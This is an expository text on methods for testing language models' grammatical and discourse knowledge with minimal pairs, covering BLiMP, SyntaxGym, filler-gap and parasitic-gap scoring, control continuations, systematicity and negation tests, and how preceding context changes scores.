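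Rare words can also affect both sentences of a pair equally. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 BLiMP sets at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per set at each level. The rarest level contains sentences like "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman". In the seven models without further training as assistants, the log probability per word of the acceptable sentences fell steadily as the words became rarer. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest level, so matching the sentences within each pair removed most of the effect of word frequency.

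The remaining losses were mostly in contrasts that depend on particular words. One item tests whether "herself" can refer to "a bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun, and a model that hasn't learned the word can't identify it as feminine. Agreement between words held up, and contrasts of word form had a median change of +0.4 points. A failure on an item with rare words may reflect a gap in vocabulary rather than grammar.

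The two sentences must also be about equally plausible, because the probability of the message cancels out only if it is the same for both. "The baby oversees the restaurant" is grammatical and "The manager oversee the restaurant" is not, but managers oversee restaurants and babies don't, so a model that has learned agreement perfectly may still prefer the second. Giving both sentences the same subject removes this problem, but plausibility can still affect how well a model does. In experiments on Polish, German and Georgian, Gallagher replaced the critical verbs or nouns with others of the same grammatical form, which made both members of a pair equally odd. The models, all small, tended to do worse on the odd pairs, although in most cases they did well on both kinds.

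An error and an implausible meaning may interact, and together raise surprisal by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. This qualifies the BLiMP team's defence that the oddity of a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" cancels out within a pair. Gallagher notes that a smaller gap on odd pairs does not by itself show that a model has failed to learn the rule. As long as the grammatical form remains more probable, the model is still responding to the error.

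Agreement items need an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, between the subject and the verb, as in the test of Linzen and colleagues. Without one, as in "The key to the cabinet is on the table" against "The key to the cabinet are on the table", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will pass. Even with an attractor, a model can pass by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence. Only an item like "Behind the cabinets the key is hidden", where a plural noun comes before the singular subject, rules that out.

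The last control concerns familiar sequences of words. "They had not ever lied" is acceptable and "They had really ever lied" is not, because "ever" normally needs a negative word earlier in the sentence. But "not ever" is also a familiar pair of words, and a model that had merely counted sequences would pass. SyntaxGym's version of the test moves the negative word further away:

- No managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
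- The managers that respected the guard have had any luck.

The word "any" has the same restriction as "ever", so the second sentence is unacceptable. The four words before "any" are the same in both sentences, so a five-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, must give "any" the same probability in both. SyntaxGym adds a version with "no" in the wrong place, "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", to catch a model that relies only on whether a negative word appears earlier.

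### Two-by-two designs

A single pair can rarely satisfy all these controls at once, and psychologists solve the problem by varying two properties independently, which gives four conditions. The standard example is the filler-gap dependency. In "I know what our uncle grabbed", the word "what" is the object of "grabbed" but does not stand after it. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "grabbed" the gap. A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler:

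| Condition | Sentence | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| "that", no gap | I know that our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests | yes |
| "what", no gap | I know what our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests | no |
| "that", gap | I know that our uncle grabbed in front of the guests | no |
| "what", gap | I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests | yes |

"The food" should have higher surprisal after "what" than after "that", because it fills the place where a gap is expected. "In front of the guests" should have lower surprisal after "what", because a gap is expected before it. Each prediction compares the same words in two contexts, so differences in frequency and length between the two phrases do not matter.

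An item counts as correct only if both predictions hold, because a model can pass the first test without having learned about gaps. Suppose a model finds clauses with "what" less predictable in general, so that every word has 2 bits more surprisal after "what" than after "that". It passes the first test, since "the food" is more surprising after "what", but it fails the second. With both predictions required, a model that ordered its surprisals at random would be correct on 25% of items, instead of 50% with only one.

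*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* applied this kind of reasoning in 34 test suites, 33 of them adapted from earlier studies. These suites became part of SyntaxGym. Each contains 20 to 30 items, and its predictions are inequalities between surprisals at particular regions. Most suites have four conditions and require every inequality to hold.

Some predictions compare one difference with another. "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" is a garden-path sentence like the one about the horse, with "found" in the place of "fell". Adding "who was" before "kicked" prevents the misreading and should lower the surprisal of "found". But extra words might lower it for an unrelated reason, so the suite includes a baseline that replaces "kicked" with "forgotten", which cannot be a main verb here. Adding "who was" must lower the surprisal of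 "found" more in the "kicked" sentence than in the "forgotten" one. Subtracting the second reduction from the first gives a difference of differences, which removes whatever effect the added words have in both sentences.

Researchers also choose how strict a criterion to use. One suite tests sentences such as "What the worker did was board the plane", where "did" calls for a verb phrase, and "What the worker repaired was the plane", where "repaired" calls for a noun phrase. Its designers considered requiring the right preference for each kind of phrase separately. They decided against it because people can make sense of "What the worker did was the plane" by taking "did" to mean "fixed". Instead, they required only that the two mismatched versions together be more surprising than the two matched ones.

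The team trained four kinds of neural model on between 1 and 42 million tokens of news text, together with a five-gram baseline. As intended, the baseline never scored appreciably above chance. The best model, a ready-made version of GPT-2, scored more than twice as high as the worst neural model. A model's average surprisal on ordinary text did not predict its score well, and the kind of model affected the score more than the amount of data did. GPT-2 complicates that comparison, because its tokens came from a much larger corpus, and versions trained on whole words scored far lower. For five suites the team also inserted irrelevant phrases before the critical region, and the largest GPT-2 was unaffected. These results date from 2020, and the models are very small by current standards. The suites touch on only 16 of the 47 topics in a standard introductory syntax textbook.

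### One effect or a difference of differences?

Researchers have disagreed about which comparison to draw from a filler-gap design, and their choice has affected what they conclude about learning. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) used the wh-effect, the surprisal of a region after a filler such as "what" minus its surprisal after "that". The wh-effect should be positive where there is no gap and negative where there is one. They concluded that models generally learn filler-gap dependencies.

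Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested a rarer construction, the parasitic gap, which is acceptable only because the sentence contains another gap. In "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely", the story is about the person it is likely to damage. English does not normally allow the first gap, after "about", but the second, after "damage", makes it acceptable. The construction is so rare that linguists use it to argue that children know more than their input could teach them, which is the "poverty of the stimulus" of the title. Lan and colleagues found that models trained on enormous amounts of text largely failed to learn the construction, which supports that argument.

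One of their items shows how much depends on the scoring. The grammatical version is "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", and the ungrammatical one fills the second gap with "you". Lan and colleagues compared the words that come directly after "bother", and GPT-2 gave them these surprisals:

| Context | "you" (no second gap) | "soon" (second gap) | "you" minus "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
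| With "who" | 4.14 bits | 22.98 bits | −18.84 bits |
| With "that" | 5.77 bits | 23.34 bits | −17.57 bits |

If GPT-2 directly preferred the grammatical version, the last column would be positive in the first row. It is strongly negative, but "you" is a much more common word than "soon", and much more likely after "bother" in any sentence. Lan and colleagues therefore also tested whether the preference for a gap is stronger with "who" than with "that". This difference of differences is −18.84 minus −17.57, or −1.27 bits, so GPT-2 fails the item on this measure too, though by a far smaller margin.

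Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, compared the two methods. In the data of Lan and colleagues, they found that the words after a gap were on average about 11.5 bits more surprising than the noun phrases that filled it, which makes the direct preference almost meaningless. They also raised two objections to the difference of differences. First, the contexts with "that" are not a clean baseline, because they also fill the first gap ("Bob's talking to Jennifer"). Second, the measure merges separate pieces of knowledge into one number. If the first gap stays the same, the difference of differences equals the wh-effect without a second gap minus the wh-effect with one. A result of 8 bits could come from 4 bits of each, or 8 bits of one and none of the other.

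To separate the effects, Pistotti and colleagues wrote items in all eight versions: "who" or "that", with and without each of the two gaps. They generated 40 items with the model Gemini 2.5, checked them by hand and kept 33. GPT-2 produced the following average wh-effects, measured at the second gap or at the phrase that fills it:

| Gaps in the sentence | Version with "who" | Wh-effect |
|---|---|---|
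| Both | who the story about is likely to damage severely | −2.61 bits |
| Second only | who the story about the politician is likely to damage severely | −3.50 bits |
| First only | who the story about is likely to damage the campaign severely | +1.32 bits |
| None | who the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign severely | +4.22 bits |

All four effects were statistically significant and in the direction expected of a model that connects fillers with gaps. On the same items, the direct preference was correct 51.5% of the time, which is chance level, while the difference of differences was correct 87.9% of the time. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure affects the verdict, and that direct comparisons of identical words are easier to interpret.

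The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the items affect the result as well as the measure. On the difference of differences, GPT-2 scored 68.8% with the original items and 19 points higher with the new ones. With the new items, that measure would have led to much the same verdict as the wh-effects. Pistotti and colleagues suggest that the original items contained ambiguities and needless complexity.

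The wh-effects also don't show that a model knows about parasitic gaps. A model that had learned only that "who" requires a gap later in the sentence would produce the two negative effects without knowing that the first gap depends on the second. This question may matter less for newer models. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgments of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and strong in Norwegian.

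### Can simple rules pass BLiMP?

Controls for intervening nouns and familiar sequences are hard to build into a large benchmark, and BLiMP applies them unevenly. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues examined it one set at a time. Of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, four put the subject next to the verb, so a model that counts word pairs can succeed. The other two contain a distracting noun, but the subject is always the first noun of the sentence. The five-gram model from the original BLiMP study scored only slightly below the neural models on the first four sets but far below chance on the other two, so only those two show that the neural models had learned a long-distance pattern.

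The team then wrote a simple rule for each set, such as "choose the sentence without the word 'ever'" or "choose the shorter sentence". None of the rules refers to sentence structure. Together they scored 84.35% on BLiMP, higher than GPT-2's original 81.5%, and solved 14 of the 67 sets completely. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, the rules reached 93.97%.

These figures show that a high score is possible without grammar, but not that any model obtained its score that way. The team knew the answers when it wrote the rules and used a different rule for each set, whereas a language model uses the same probabilities for every set. A model that learns from text is a fairer comparison. The team trained five-gram models on about 5 million words of speech to children, the same data used to train BabyBERTa, a small neural model. The word-based version averaged 50.72% on BLiMP,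 about chance, while BabyBERTa averaged 60.72%, but the word-based version still scored higher on 18 of the 67 sets. Counts of short word sequences therefore cannot explain a high average, but they can explain success on particular sets, which is a good reason to report results for each set alongside such a baseline.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend another source of items, the LI-Adger dataset, whose sentences come from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook. Linguists wrote eight plausible versions of each of its 519 sentence types. Every model was further from human performance on this dataset than on BLiMP. A three-word model scored with SLOR did about as well as BabyBERTa, so hand-made items do not automatically rule out simple explanations either.

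The pairs themselves may cause part of the difficulty. One sentence in a pair can be longer than the other, as in "John tried to win" and "John tried himself to win". Another pair contrasts "Sarah counted the change accurately" with "Sarah accurately counted the change". The dataset marks the second as ungrammatical, but people rated the two almost equally, at 1.23 and 1.21 on a scale where 0 is the average rating and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A model that prefers the second sentence fails the item, even though its preference barely differs from human judgment. Loosely matched or doubtful pairs can therefore understate what a model knows, while template-made pairs can overstate it.

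### Templates or hand-written items

Templates make it easy to hold everything constant and produce thousands of items, but because the items in a set share one structure, adding more of them only gives a more precise answer to the same narrow question. People usually check only a few of the items. Liu and colleagues generated 300 pairs for each of the 118 Chinese constructions in ZhoBLiMP and had native speakers judge five pairs from each. The speakers agreed with the intended answers 94.6% of the time.

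Hand-written items can be natural and varied, and people can judge every one of them, but the sets are small. In *BLiMP-RO*, between 50 and 56 native speakers judged each item, but there are only about ten pairs per construction. Someya and Oseki took the Japanese pairs in *JBLiMP* from journal articles in theoretical linguistics, which brought in complex constructions but yielded only 331 pairs. Items need careful writing even when a language model produces the first draft. Pistotti and colleagues had to discard 7 of their 40 items, including one with "believed who", whose "who" versions were all ungrammatical because "believe" cannot introduce such a clause.

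BLiMP-NL, a Dutch benchmark, combines the two approaches, with ten hand-written pairs per set and 90 that a program generated and people checked. This seems the best compromise when the budget allows, since models are sensitive to the choice of words. Across the eight versions of a sentence type in the LI-Adger data, human ratings varied by an average of 0.288 standard deviations, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 or more. One or two sentences per structure can therefore misrepresent a model even when they would be enough for testing people.

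### How many items are enough?

A score from a small suite is a rough estimate. If a model passes 34 of 40 items, the 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 71% to 93%. For 850 of 1,000 items, it narrows to between 83% and 87%. For 8 of 10, it runs from 49% to 94%, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Two models that score 80% and 90% on a suite of 30 items may be equally good. GPT-2's 87.9% on the parasitic-gap items corresponds to 29 of 33, with an interval from about 73% to 95%.

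Researchers often estimate such intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing items, with repetition, and measuring how much the score varies. The interval describes how the score might vary with new items of the same kind. Warstadt and colleagues reasonably assumed that 1,000 pairs per set would keep random noise low, but results from 1,000 fillings of one template are weak evidence of how the model would do on the same rule in a different structure.

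The interval also does not describe what would happen if someone trained the model again. *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) compares two ways of dividing text into tokens, with three training runs for each, on all 67,000 BLiMP pairs. The gap between the methods was 4.0 points in small models and 2.9 points in larger ones, a change of 1.1 points. Bootstrapping the items gave an interval from 0.8 to 1.4 for this change, which makes it look secure. However, the change had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the three training runs, and adding test sentences would not reduce that variation.

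## What goes wrong when the contrast spans two sentences?

The controls for single sentences depend on knowing where the error is and on pairing two texts that share a message. Neither condition holds when the contrast is between two contexts. "The woman play the guitar" has an error at a particular word, but "John doesn't own a dog. It has a red collar" has no error and is only infelicitous.

Without an error at one word, the evidence spreads over a clause. After "John doesn't own a dog", the word "it" is still harmless. A reader grows suspicious at "has" and can be sure only at "collar". These invented surprisals show what this does to the scoring:

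| Token | After "John owns a dog." | After "John doesn't own a dog." |
|---|---|---|
| It | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| has | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| a | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| red | 9 bits | 9 bits |
| collar | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Total | 21 bits | 25 bits |

The whole continuation is 4 bits more surprising after the negative context, as it should be. But "it" is 1 bit less surprising there, so a researcher who scored only the pronoun would reach the wrong conclusion. Schuster and Linzen therefore score whole continuations, although this means any word in the clause can affect the result for reasons unrelated to reference.

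The two versions also no longer share a message, which is harder to fix. Hu and colleagues' definition of a minimal pair requires one sentence to be a failed attempt at the other, but "John doesn't own a dog" means the opposite of "John owns a dog". They discuss only single sentences, so the implication for discourse is an inference from their account.

The researcher measures the probability of the continuation given the context, so it doesn't matter whether people write more often about owning dogs than about not owning them. This probability should be low after the negative context, because people who have just denied owning a dog seldom want to describe its collar. But the two contexts also affect what people write next for other reasons. People who mention owning a dog tend to describe it, while people who mention not owning one tend to explain why or change the subject. In the guitar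 pair, the probability of the message cancelled out, which left the rarity of the error. In the dog pair nobody has made an error, so the effect of infelicity is itself a difference in how probable the messages are, and it is mixed with other differences of the same kind.

### The control continuation

Schuster and Linzen describe a related problem. A model's probabilities for all possible continuations of a context add up to 1, so one very likely continuation leaves less for the others. Suppose that after "John owns a dog" a model gives "He loves it" a probability of 0.9. All other continuations must share the remaining 0.1, and "It has a red collar" could rank second with 0.010. After "John doesn't own a dog", the model might spread its probability over many continuations, and the same sentence could rank fiftieth with 0.012. A direct comparison of the two probabilities would then favor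 the infelicitous text, although the model ranks the continuation far higher after "John owns a dog".

Their remedy is a control continuation, "It is not a big deal", in which "it" does not refer back to a dog and which therefore fits both contexts. Call the referential continuation R and the control N. Instead of the probability of R, they compare its relative probability:

relative probability of R = P(R | context) / [P(R | context) + P(N | context)]

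The model passes if this value is higher after the affirmative context than after the negative one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P(N | context) gives (R/N) / (R/N + 1), which rises whenever R/N rises. Comparing the two relative probabilities is therefore the same as comparing the two ratios of R to N. Here is the example with invented values for N (real probabilities of whole sentences are much smaller, but only the ratios matter):

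| Context | R | N | R/N | Relative probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog. | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| John doesn't own a dog. | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.4 | 0.29 |

The model now passes, since 0.67 is greater than 0.29. R's surprisal is 1 bit lower than N's after the affirmative context and 1.3 bits higher after the negative one. This gives a difference of differences of 2.3 bits, the same kind of measure researchers use for filler-gap sentences.

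Any influence that multiplies R and N by the same factor cancels out. In the stock continuation story, "He loves it" reduces both R and N to a sixth of what they would otherwise be. Undoing this would raise R after the affirmative context from 0.010 to 0.060, five times its probability after the negative context, so the model does favour the felicitous text.

The same four numbers could also arise if there is no stock continuation and negation makes "It is not a big deal" six times as probable. This is plausible, since people often play something down after mentioning that somebody lacks it. The probability of R hardly changes, and even rises a little after the negative context. Such a model would not have connected the negation with the missing dog, yet it would get the same scores of 0.67 and 0.29 and pass. The formula assumes that N fits both contexts equally well, but a continuation can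 be felicitous in two contexts without being equally likely in them.

A researcher can guard against this by also reporting the direct comparison. If R alone is more probable after the affirmative context, a change in N can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and Frank (2024) used both measures, with the same control sentence, in *LIEDER*, a test of how models use definite and indefinite noun phrases. The models included Llama 2 and Llama 3, open models from Meta. The two measures gave qualitatively the same results, which suggests that neither problem had much effect on their items.

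### Four contrasts and a rival explanation

For their first experiment, Schuster and Linzen wrote 16 base contexts by hand, each with different nouns and verbs, and made four contrasts from each, which gave 64 items. The contrasts draw on work from 1976 by the linguist Lauri Karttunen on when an indefinite noun phrase such as "a cake" introduces something that later sentences can refer to:

| Contrast | Introduces a cake | Does not introduce a cake |
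|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negation | Michael baked a cake | Michael didn't bake a cake |
| Affirmative and modal | Michael baked a cake | Michael wants to bake a cake |
| "Know" and "doubt" | I know that Michael baked a cake | I doubt that Michael baked a cake |
| "Managed" and "failed" | Michael managed to bake a cake | Michael failed to bake a cake |

In these items, the referential continuation was "it was the best thing at the picnic" and the control was "it's not a big deal". Schuster and Linzen tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest GPT-3 then available, which had an estimated 175 billion. They also asked people which continuation made more sense and collected ten judgments for each context.

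The models passed almost every item for negation, modals and "failed". For "know" and "doubt" they performed at about chance, and the five models agreed on fewer than a third of the items. People answered as theory predicts for negation and "failed", but often accepted the supposedly odd continuation after modals and "doubt", so the models' results on those two contrasts are hard to interpret.

Schuster and Linzen point out that even the good results have a rival explanation. A model might have learned only that clauses with a negation, a modal or a verb like "fail" often come before an "it" that refers to nothing in particular, as in "it's not a big deal". Such a model would raise N after "Michael didn't bake a cake" without working out whether there is a cake. This is the less flattering explanation from the invented example, and the relative probability can't rule it out.

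### Two nouns in one context

The second experiment removes the need for a control sentence by keeping the context fixed and changing the continuation. Each context mentions two things and introduces only one of them:

- John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat. The dog follows him wherever he goes.
- John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat. # The cat follows him wherever he goes.

Both continuations now draw on the same total probability, so a stock continuation such as "He loves it" affects them equally. Both contexts contain the same negation, so a model can't distinguish them by linking negation to a non-referential "it". Both continuations also stay on topic, which made it easier for people to choose between them than between a continuation about a cake at a picnic and "it's not a big deal".

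Schuster and Linzen call these continuations coreferential, because "the dog" and "a dog" stand for the same animal. They added a non-coreferential pair for every context:

- The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else.
- # The dog that he liked had been adopted by someone else.

"The cat that he liked" introduces a new cat, so it makes sense after a sentence about not owning one. "The dog that he liked" is odd because John already has a dog, and a reader would take the phrase to mean that dog. The correct noun is therefore the one that was wrong in the coreferential pair.

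This reversal rules out a simple shortcut, which is to avoid nouns that come soon after "doesn't". A model using that shortcut would choose "the dog" over "the cat" in both cases, so it would pass the coreferential pair without representing discourse entities but fail the non-coreferential one.

The team wrote 16 new base contexts and again used all four contrasts. For each combination of context and contrast, they varied which noun came first and whether the clause that introduces an entity came first, which gave four versions. With two kinds of continuation, this makes 16 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 512 items. People chose as predicted on almost all of them, including those with modals and "doubt", so this time human judgments provide a clear standard for evaluating the models.

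None of the models met this criterion. With coreferential continuations, every model except the smallest GPT-2 was above chance on three of the four contrasts. On the fourth, the modal items, only GPT-3 was significantly above chance. The GPT-2 models did worse on the non-coreferential continuations, where most of the smaller models were at or below chance. On the negation items, the smallest GPT-2 tended to choose the noun that the context had introduced, as a model with the shortcut would. GPT-3 was above chance on all four contrasts in the non-coreferential condition. It was the best model throughout but did worse than people.

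### Passing in all four orders

Because each group of four contexts uses the same words in different arrangements, Schuster and Linzen could also ask whether a model gives the expected answer on every arrangement. They call this property systematicity. Here are the four versions of one negation item, with the answers that two crude strategies would give when the continuation is "The shirt is blue" or "The hat is blue":

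| Context | Right noun | Always "shirt" | Always the last noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat. | shirt | right | wrong |
| Mary found a hat at the store but she didn't find a shirt. | hat | wrong | wrong |
| Mary didn't find a shirt at the store but she found a hat. | hat | wrong | right |
| Mary didn't find a hat at the store but she found a shirt. | shirt | right | right |

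Each strategy scores 50% by item and 0% on systematicity, since neither passes all four versions. A model that always prefers "shirt" therefore gets about the same by-item score as one that guesses. The guessing model would score about 6% on systematicity, the chance of getting all four versions right by luck.

Fixed preferences of this kind were common in the small models. The smallest GPT-2 gave the higher probability to the same noun in all four versions in 52.3% of cases, the next size up in 43.8% and GPT-3 in 7%. Random guessing would do so in 12.5% of cases, so the small models' preferences largely did not depend on which noun the context had introduced, whereas GPT-3's did.

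GPT-3 nevertheless did much worse on the strict measure than on the ordinary one. Zhu and Frank put its systematic success at barely above 50%. Some of this drop comes from requiring all four versions to be right. A model that gets each version right 85% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets all four right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). A low systematicity score therefore shows that a model is unreliable, but it takes an analysis of the errors to show that word order is responsible. Zhu and Frank analysed the errors and found that the position of the clause that introduces the entity did affect accuracy.

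The fixed-context design also brings back a problem that the first experiment avoided. Dogs tend to follow people more than cats do, so a model may prefer "The dog follows him" to "The cat follows him" after any context. Suppose this preference is 3 bits, and a context shifts it by 2 bits towards whichever animal it introduces. The model then favours "the dog" by 5 bits after a context that introduces a dog, and still favours it by 1 bit after one that introduces a cat. It fails every context with a cat and scores 0% on systematicity, although its preference shifts by 4 bits in the right direction between the two contexts.

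A difference of differences between the two contexts would give this model full credit, but whether it deserves any depends on the research question. The 4-bit shift is good evidence that the model has registered which animal exists, while the strict measure is more informative about whether it would avoid mentioning a cat that doesn't exist. People passed both tests, since their choices followed the context whichever noun it introduced. Reporting the ordinary score, the systematic score and the size of the shift would let readers see which kind of failure occurred.

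Passing all four orders would still be evidence only about a model's behaviour. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, distinguish behavioural systematicity from representational systematicity, which concerns whether a model encodes a sentence's structure internally. They trace the distinction to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that a system without structured representations may give correct answers on particular tasks but cannot guarantee them on new combinations. On that view, four orders of one item are a small sample of the combinations that a systematic speaker would handle.

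### Is negation really the cause?

Adding "didn't" to a context changes its meaning, but it also makes the context longer and its wording less common. Any of these changes could move the probability of what follows. A test by Kletz, Amsili and Candito shows how to separate them. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, worked with masked models and built items like this one:

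Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___.

They kept only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model's top choice for the blank was the verb from the first sentence, so the rate of repetition started at 100%. Then they negated one of the two sentences. If Jessica doesn't like to smoke, she is not happy to smoke, and if she is not happy to smoke, she doesn't like to. Repeating the verb now contradicts the context, so a model that handles negation should stop repeating it.

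They also made two changes that should matter much less. If both sentences are negative, repetition is natural again. Adding "very" before "happy" leaves the situation as it was. The table gives the fall in repetition, in percentage points, for two models from 2018 and 2019:

| Change to the text | Expected fall | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the first sentence | large | 16.5 | 82.8 |
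| Negate the second sentence | large | 44.7 | 64.7 |
| Negate both sentences | small | 9.7 | 43.5 |
| Add "very" to the second sentence | small | 42.9 | 26.0 |

"Very" affects BERT-large almost as much as "not" does. The fall in the second row therefore shows little more than that the model is unstable, although that row alone would suggest that it takes some account of negation. RoBERTa-large responds far more to a single negation than to "very", but too strongly when both sentences are negative.

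A further control tests whether the model connects the two sentences. Kletz and colleagues replaced "She" with a name, either the one in the first sentence or a different one. If the second sentence is about somebody else, the first person's dislike of smoking is irrelevant and repetition should not fall. Negating the first sentence lowered RoBERTa-large's repetition by 64.1 points with the same name, but by only 1.9 with a different name of the same gender and by 10.8 with one of the other gender. Negating the second sentence lowered BERT-large's repetition by 41.1 points with the same name and by 47.9 with a different name of the same gender, so its response did not depend on who the sentence was about.

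An earlier version of the test, by Reto Gubelmann and Siegfried Handschuh, lacked such matching. Its affirmative and negative contexts used different verb phrases, and some items contained words like "really" in the second sentence. When Kletz and colleagues replicated part of it, BERT-large repeated the ruled-out verb in 3.3% of negative items without "really" and in 73.6% of those with it.

The test works only for masked models, and Kletz and colleagues expect it would need a complete redesign for models that generate text. The controls are easier to adapt. A researcher using the dog items could add a harmless word, as in "John still owns a dog", and check that "It has a red collar" stays about as probable as before. Schuster and Linzen's first experiment has no such control.

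### Tests on later models

Nobody appears to have re-run Schuster and Linzen's two sets of items on models from 2025 or 2026. Their figures cover only GPT-2 and GPT-3, from 2019 and 2020, so we can't tell from them how far the problem persists in current systems. One obstacle to re-running the items is that the method needs a probability for every token of a text that the researcher supplies, and not every model makes these available. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, could not test GPT-4o for this reason. Another obstacle is that the items have been public since 2022. Schuster and Linzen ask researchers to use them only on models that have not trained on similar examples, which is difficult to establish for a model trained on more recent web text.

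Zhu and colleagues come closest to a re-run. They tested four Llama models from 2024, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and two older OpenAI models on new items of a similar kind. One set compared these contexts for the continuation "It was just away on the meadow":

- The farmer owned a cow.
- The farmer didn't own a cow.
- It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow.

The two negations in the last context cancel out, so it introduces a cow just as the first does. All six models gave the continuation a higher probability after the plain affirmative than after the single negation. Three of them had trouble with the double negation, and the two models with 8 billion parameters gave the continuation a higher probability after the single negation than after the double one. People preferred the felicitous text in both comparisons, though less consistently with the double negation.

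The double negation is also awkward and uncommon, which alone might have lowered the scores. Zhu and colleagues therefore added "In fact" to the start of the continuation so that it followed more naturally. Most models then did better with the double negation. But all six reversed their preference on the simple comparison, giving "In fact, it was just away on the meadow" a higher probability after "The farmer didn't own a cow" than after "The farmer owned a cow". The human preferences did not change.

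Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on particular words and are not systematic, but their measure may partly explain this result. They compared the probability of the continuation directly across contexts, without a control sentence, and "In fact" is a common way to go on after a denial ("The farmer didn't own a cow. In fact, he had never seen one"). Those two words alone could make the whole continuation more probable after the negative context, even if the model gave the rest a low probability. Scoring only the words after "In fact" would show whether this happened. This is the same problem of the two distributions, except that here it would make a model look worse.

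For another set of items, Zhu and colleagues built a control from nearly the same words as the test. "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" is felicitous, but with "Every farmer" the second sentence is odd, because "he" has no particular farmer to refer to. "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest" is fine, because the pronoun is in the same sentence. Moving the pronoun into its own sentence should therefore lower the probability more after "every" than after "a". Comparing the two drops removes the general effect of splitting a sentence in two, and it doesn't require a sentence like "It is not a big deal" to be equally likely everywhere. The Llama models passed about 75% of these items, while people were close to perfect.

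Other work from 2026 uses parts of the design on different questions. *When Context Misleads* tests whether "again" fits what two people did earlier in a text, and reverses the order of the two in half of the versions. It covers small models trained on Dutch, so it suggests that crossing the order has become a normal precaution but doesn't show how frontier systems perform. Yanaka and Yamamoto study negation within single sentences. They gave models ten worked examples and then asked which words in a new sentence the negation affects. Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out those words and 32.6% when it had to name only the last of them. Both tasks need the same knowledge, so testing only one format would have given a misleading picture of it.

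### What the preceding text does to a score

Context is part of each item in a discourse test, whereas grammar tests usually have none and researchers have to decide whether adding it matters. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) put up to about 1,000 tokens of text before the BLiMP pairs and 23 of the SyntaxGym suites. Both sentences in a pair received the same text, so the comparison between them remained fair. The models tested were GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters.

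Wikipedia passages of any length placed before the test sentences had no significant effect on accuracy, but sentences from the same test set did. Acceptable examples of the construction under test raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Unacceptable examples with the same kind of error as the sentence to be rejected lowered it sharply. For the largest OPT model, accuracy fell by more than 70 points, to far below chance, once the preceding text exceeded 700 tokens. Unacceptable sentences with other kinds of error lowered accuracy by at most about 20 points. The effects grew with the length of the preceding text, and unacceptable examples lowered accuracy most in the largest model.

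Sinha and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the preceding text. After dozens of sentences like "The woman play the guitar", a model gives similar sentences a higher probability. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the effect comes from shared words or shared sentence structure, but these correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.18 and 0.11 when they compared whole sets of constructions). The models are old and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on recent ones, but recent models also learn in context, and the larger models in the study showed the effect too.

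Researchers testing discourse should score each item in a separate context. If they run several items in one long text, the model may learn from the infelicitous ones that people in this text describe dogs that don't exist. The later items would then measure how well the model has adapted to the earlier ones.

Context can also change the scores without changing what is felicitous. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the title of a text and the distance between a referring expression and its antecedent, the earlier phrase it refers to. All the versions were coherent, but in GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B and Mistral-7B, average surprisal was lowest when the title made the antecedent the topic and the antecedent was near, and highest when neither was true. If two contexts in a discourse test differ in how prominently or how far back they mention the dog,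 part of the measured gap will come from that difference.

Adding context to help a model can also change which of two models looks better, or by how much. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), full definitions raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from 44.7% to 68.0% in a task about causal statements, but raised that of a model with 14 billion only from 76.7% to 78.0%. In a task on figurative language, extra definitions lowered the larger model's success at telling the cases apart from 96.7% to 93.3% on one scale.

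Context affects people's judgments too. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Lau and colleagues collected ratings of sentences with relevant context, irrelevant context and no context. Context narrowed the range of ratings, and flawed sentences were rated higher when the preceding text was clearly related and helped to explain their meaning. A model whose preferences weaken in context may therefore be doing what people do, and a comparison with human judgments is fair only if the people read the same preceding text.

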